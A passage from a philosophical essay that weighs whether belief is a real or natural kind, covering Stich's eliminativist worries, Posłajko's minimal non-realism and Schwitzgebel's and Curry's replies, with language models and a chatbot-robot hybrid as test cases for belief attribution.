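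This explains the unclear cases quite well. Mrs T said what we would say but had lost most of the beliefs we connect with it. Malcolm's dog goes to the same tree we might go to but knows nothing about oaks. A language model gives many of the answers we would give but does not chase or search for things as people and dogs do. Each resembles us in some ways but not others, and which ways matter depends on why we are asking whether it has beliefs.

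Stich thought this made belief unsuitable for a science of the mind. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people who believe two things usually believe what obviously follows from them. Mrs T's mind may have gone on handling the remains of her memories much as our minds handle ours. But if we can't say what she believed, we can't apply the generalisation to her. Stich wanted to classify mental states by how they interact with one another, so that the same laws could cover people very unlike the psychologist.

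This would be a problem even if belief weren't vague. "Taller than the person speaking" is fairly precise, but a biologist who sorted animals by it would find few laws, and a shorter colleague would have to sort them again. By contrast, baldness is vague but doesn't depend in this way on how much hair the observer has.

Stich also argued, with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon, that certain neural network models of memory conflict with the ordinary idea of belief. We ordinarily suppose that one belief can cause an action while another has nothing to do with it. But in these networks the same connections store many pieces of information at once, so there may be no separate part for each belief, and no good sense in which one belief caused the action and another didn't. This argument doesn't depend on borderline cases either.

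Neither argument shows by itself that there are no beliefs. Mallon, Machery and colleagues set out the two extra steps needed to reach that conclusion. The first is that the word "belief" refers to whatever fits our ordinary description of beliefs, or comes close. The second is that science shows nothing does. They credit the philosopher William Lycan with pointing out that this reasoning depends on a particular theory of how words refer. Someone who thinks whales are fish has a false theory about whales, but the word "whale" still refers to them. Stich later stopped finding his own argument convincing.

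His doubts about science are more serious, but he may be too pessimistic. Schleihauf and colleagues correctly predicted when chimpanzees would change their choices without knowing exactly how a chimpanzee thinks of a box. Smolin and Wilder used one estimate of a model's degree of belief to predict many of its answers. Chimpanzees and language models are very different from the people studying them, so some useful generalisations about belief don't depend on similarity.

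### Existing without being real

Posłajko thinks that beliefs exist and that what we say about people's beliefs is often true. But he denies that belief is a real kind, because he thinks there is almost nothing to discover about people who share a belief beyond the fact that they share it. He calls his view minimal non-realism.

He compares believers to heads of state. Heads of state certainly exist, and diplomats have good reasons to know who they are. But some have mostly ceremonial duties and others are close to dictators, so we don't expect to find surprising truths that hold for all of them.

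Posłajko's main argument is that a belief has no typical effects by itself. In an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright, one person who believes that the sea is cold refuses to swim, while another plunges in because he likes cold water or wants to look tough. Weak will and eccentric opinions about other things also affect what people do. Posłajko concludes that very little follows from someone's belief that the sea is cold, except perhaps that they will say so or nod when somebody else does.

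I don't think this is enough to show that belief explains little. A single force doesn't tell us how an object will move either, because other forces may be acting on it. We usually know something about a person's desires, and beliefs and desires together can be very informative, as they were when the human overheard Mrs Gardner. Posłajko could answer that we make such predictions by unconscious processes that don't involve ascribing beliefs, and put the result into words afterwards. If so, the success of the predictions would not be good evidence for beliefs. But he would still have to explain why a description in terms of beliefs and desires lets other people make the same prediction.

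Posłajko's argument doesn't rely on vagueness. He says that heads of state aren't a natural kind, although it is usually quite clear who is one. He is willing to count predators as a natural kind if they share enough surprising properties, even though there are borderline cases, such as animals that mostly scavenge and occasionally hunt. So he can't be assuming that real properties have sharp boundaries. If scientists discovered enough generalisations about believers, he would have to count belief as real, even if the word stayed as vague as it is now.

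He accepts that this could happen. Hensel worries that testing for natural kinds makes realism too easy to defend, because whenever a theory of belief fails, a realist can say that beliefs are real but different from what we thought. Posłajko replies that we should preserve what made the question interesting. A realist needs states that have contents and cause behaviour, and if nothing does both, calling something else a belief won't help the realist.

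### Schwitzgebel's reply

Posłajko also thinks that most people misunderstand their own beliefs. When we say that Sydney went to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it, he takes us to mean that something stored inside her caused her to go. Schwitzgebel points out that "because" doesn't always introduce an inner cause. A glass can break because it was fragile, and the slope of a curve can increase because its equation is exponential. He thinks the everyday idea of belief is mixed, since people sometimes talk as if beliefs were items in storage but also judge what someone believes by what that person says and does.

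Posłajko grants that "because" has these other uses, but he thinks the causal reading is simpler, since it lets the word mean the same thing for people as for most other things. Kalis, in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, questions whether people need to explain behaviour by inner causes. By Posłajko's account, she draws on anthropological work about communities that explain behaviour without them and still get on perfectly well. He takes this as support for his own view, because it suggests that people can predict one another without assuming such causes.

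Schwitzgebel accepts that belief may not be a natural kind, but he thinks it is "real enough", in the same way as everyday categories such as fish. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a tuna, so a biologist interested in ancestry may not find "fish" a very useful category. Fish still exist, though, and you can be wrong about whether something is one.

Curry raises a different objection to Posłajko in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*. He argues that if our social practices create beliefs, then any reason to say they exist is also a reason to say they are real, even by Posłajko's own definition. Posłajko answers that we can truly call someone a head of state without being able to predict much about them. That seems right, so Curry needs to show that knowing what people believe is more useful than knowing that someone is a head of state, as everyday experience strongly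 suggests.

Schwitzgebel also argues that Posłajko should welcome talk of robots' beliefs, because if there is no hidden fact about what belief really is, we can extend the word to robots when that is useful. Posłajko is more cautious. He imagines a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner, which answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers and finds its way around, but has no plans or motives of its own. He thinks its dispositions may be too limited for it to count as a believer, whereas Schwitzgebel would require less for belief\*.

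They could agree about everything this robot does and still disagree about whether to say it believes the kitchen floor is dirty. Posłajko thinks we should also ask whether calling such machines believers would serve our social and moral aims. That is a sensible question when deciding how to use a word, but it wouldn't help us discover a fact about the robot, such as whether it had a virus.
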